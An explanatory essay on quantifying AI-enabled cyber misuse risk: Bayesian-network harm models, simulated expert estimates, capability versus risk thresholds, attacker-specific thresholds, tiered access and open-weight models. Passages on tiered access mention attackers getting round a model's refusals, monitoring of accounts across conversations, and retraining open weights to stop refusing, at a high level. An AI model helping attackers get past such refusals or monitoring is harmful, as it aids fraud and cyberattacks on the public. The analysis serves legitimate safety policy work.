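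These figures imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. The individual estimates are much weaker. The researchers thought there could be 1 to 40 such gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts, so the total could range from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. The estimate of 350 attempts also assumes that about 10 percent succeed. At the 6.4 percent used in the final calculation, the estimate would be about 550.

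#### How AI changed the estimates

The researchers approached 43 security experts, nine of whom gave estimates for this example, discussed them and then revised them. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the role of five different experts.

With the AI of October 2025, expected harm rose most in proportional terms for invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help criminals research victims and write convincing emails. Expected harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues suspect part of the fall came from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

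Across the nine models, AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. This is a good reason to estimate each class separately, because a company that tested only novices could miss a larger effect on another class. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of an increase, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police. AI could still make a low success rate more useful by letting a gang try many times within one attack, which this method counts as a higher chance of success.

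The simulated experts are a questionable substitute for real ones. In the one case where both gave estimates, their probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. But human experts also make mistakes, and one gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the original estimate.

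Even the simulated experts were very uncertain. With the AI of late 2025, their 90 percent range for yearly damage from these ransomware gangs ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. A regulator with a $500 million limit could not have determined from this estimate whether AI had pushed the damage over it.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, that defenders don't improve and that each step either succeeds or fails completely. They handle rare disasters poorly because they rely on experts' estimates of typical damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the nine models add up to the total risk of cyberattacks. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree than for deciding whether to release an AI system.

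### Updating the estimate with new evidence

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, the method that Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley recommend for setting cyber thresholds. In a Bayesian network, each uncertain fact is a point, with arrows to the facts that depend on it. When new evidence changes the probability of one fact, the network recalculates the others.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model can run a long fraud by itself. If the model can do this, there is a 50 percent chance that yearly fraud losses will rise by more than $1 billion. If it can't, the chance is 5 percent. The overall chance of such a rise is therefore 18.5 percent.

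The company then runs a test that a capable model passes 80 percent of the time and an incapable one passes 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30 to 77 percent, and the chance of the $1 billion rise goes from 18.5 to 40 percent. If the company had set its limit at a 25 percent chance of that rise, passing this one test would put the model over the limit. Later evidence, such as police reports or a new fraud filter at the banks, would change the estimate again.

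Jackson and colleagues try the approach on phishing. They consider how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the supporting infrastructure and the number of attacks, and how it can help defenders. They aim to turn a general worry about phishing into quantities that people can measure and monitor, but they don't propose a particular threshold.

A Bayesian network needs a probability for each outcome under every combination of the facts that affect it. If ten yes-or-no facts affect one outcome, the network needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts have to guess many of them. The network makes these guesses visible and keeps them consistent, but it can't make them accurate. Murray and colleagues avoided needing so many probabilities by linking each factor to only one of their two benchmarks, though neither benchmark tests social engineering.

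### Should the limit be on capability or on risk?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by no more than one percentage point.

Supporters of capability thresholds point out that anyone with access to a model can check them, for example by counting how often it breaks into a test network. A one-point increase in the chance of a rare disaster can't be observed directly. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because experts can agree on the definition before testing starts. A dispute about the number of criminal gangs would be much more damaging once a company had a finished model and a release date. A company could also keep its model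 below a risk threshold by choosing optimistic estimates.

The argument for risk thresholds is that people want to limit harm, and a model's abilities are only one cause of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises capability thresholds for often neglecting the threat landscape, including who the attackers are. A model whose success rate stays at 2 percent becomes more dangerous if the number of gangs doubles, and less dangerous if firms fix their software faster. Koessler and colleagues add that companies can measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one.

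Other industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These industries have decades of operating records and equipment whose faults engineers can study, whereas AI developers have few records of harm and face criminals who change their methods in response to safeguards.

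Numerical forecasts can help even when the data are poor, because people can find out that the forecasts were wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If damage doesn't rise, the forecasters can look for their mistake. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to disprove. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes the term "meaningful uplift", which identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers regulators would need to enforce it consistently.

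Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, then use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $50 million of added harm a year from 200 criminal groups that couldn't carry out a certain attack without AI. Each group can make 500 attempts a year, and each success causes $100,000 of damage. Together the groups make 100,000 attempts a year, and 500 successes would bring the harm to $50 million, so the capability threshold is a success rate of 0.5 percent.

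Testers can check a model against that figure. About 600 failures in a row, which would cost $12,000 to run, would be good evidence that the model's success rate is below the threshold. If the number of groups later doubled to 400, the threshold would fall to 0.25 percent, even though the model hadn't changed. Setting thresholds this way seems the best use of risk estimates at present, because the regulator and the company can argue about the number of groups before testing, and the testers only have to measure a success rate.

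### Objections to thresholds based on actors

The inputs are guesses, and SaferAI's range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year suggests they can be far off. But a company that picks a 10 percent cutoff without naming an attacker is also guessing, and its guess is harder to criticise because nobody can see the assumptions behind it. Some conclusions also hold despite large errors. The group with $10,000 wanted a 90 percent chance of success, which costs only $2,280 at a 2 percent success rate. The company could have overestimated the group's budget fourfold and still reached the right decision.

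The objection is much stronger for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, but finds too little evidence to set a figure for biology. A company can still compare what different attackers could do with its model's help, but it shouldn't present the result as a precise number of expected deaths.

A developer could also make its model look safe by choosing convenient actors, such as by considering only a hobbyist with $100 when evaluating the 2 percent model. Zhang suggests that evaluators describe the attacker before they test the model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Gupta and colleagues did something like this in their study for Amazon. They gave their lone attacker $7,500 and a black-market smuggler in a nuclear scenario $75,000.

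Choosing the attacker in advance stops a company from switching to a different one after a bad result, but the company could still choose badly. A study of a lone attacker with $7,500 could miss the danger from a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. A standard list of attacker classes from a regulator would be harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears the harm.

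The hardest objection to setting separate thresholds is that every class of actor can use the same released model. If a criminal group needs a success rate of only 0.5 percent, it doesn't matter that a spy service needs 5 percent. The actor with the lowest requirement seems to set the threshold for everyone, which would make the rest of the analysis pointless.

That would be true if every success did the same harm. A spammer can profit from one sale in millions of emails, but a threshold that low would restrict almost every model to prevent a few more spam messages. Adding up the harm avoids this problem because it gives little weight to the actor with the lowest requirement if that actor does little extra damage. The objection still applies when that actor is also very harmful, as the criminal groups are in the table of added harm. Developers can sometimes respond by giving different people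 access to different abilities.

### Limiting access by type of user

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, then let more defenders use them through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version with stricter limits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues for making such tiers a regular part of safety policy. It proposes using companies' existing thresholds and evaluations to decide who can use which abilities.

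When access to a model is tiered, evaluators need a success rate for each version. They can compare the public version's rate with the rate anonymous criminals would need, and the full version's rate with the rate needed by anyone who could pass the checks or steal an approved account.

Refusals alone may not stop someone who can keep trying from misusing the public version. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get round its limits on cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose refusals block 91.5 percent of the $10,000 group's attempts at random, and a blocked attempt still costs $20. The group's success rate per attempt would fall from 2 percent to 0.17 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once would still be 57 percent. If the group also lost a $200 account on 5 percent of attempts, that chance would fall to 43 percent. The real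 chance could be higher, because a group that finds one reliable way round the refusals can reuse it.

OpenAI therefore also monitors use across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. With monitoring, a criminal risks discovery on each attempt, as a spy does. Discovery is still less serious for the criminal, who can usually open another account, than for a spy who needs access to one particular ministry.

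Vetting works less well against insiders. A programmer at a power company may qualify for the full version because of the same job that makes an attack possible. Spy services can also set up respectable front companies. Strict vetting can also shut out defenders, since a small hospital may need help finding flaws in its software but lack the staff to apply for access. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause legitimate users more trouble at launch than it wanted in the long run.

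None of this works once a company publishes a model's weights. It can't check who downloads them, monitor how they are used or take them back, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to compare the model's unrestricted success rate with what every class of attacker needs. They can subtract the harm attackers could already do with other open models, but they should allow for future attackers too. At $20 an attempt, the hobbyist with $100 has a 10 percent chance of success. If the price of running the same model falls to $2 an attempt, the same $100 buys 50 attempts and a 64 percent chance.

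Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on closed models are useful. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If an open model reaches Astra's abilities in that time, criminals will no longer need to get past OpenAI's checks. Vetted access would therefore give defenders a head start of some months, which helps only if they use it to find and fix the flaws the open model could exploit.
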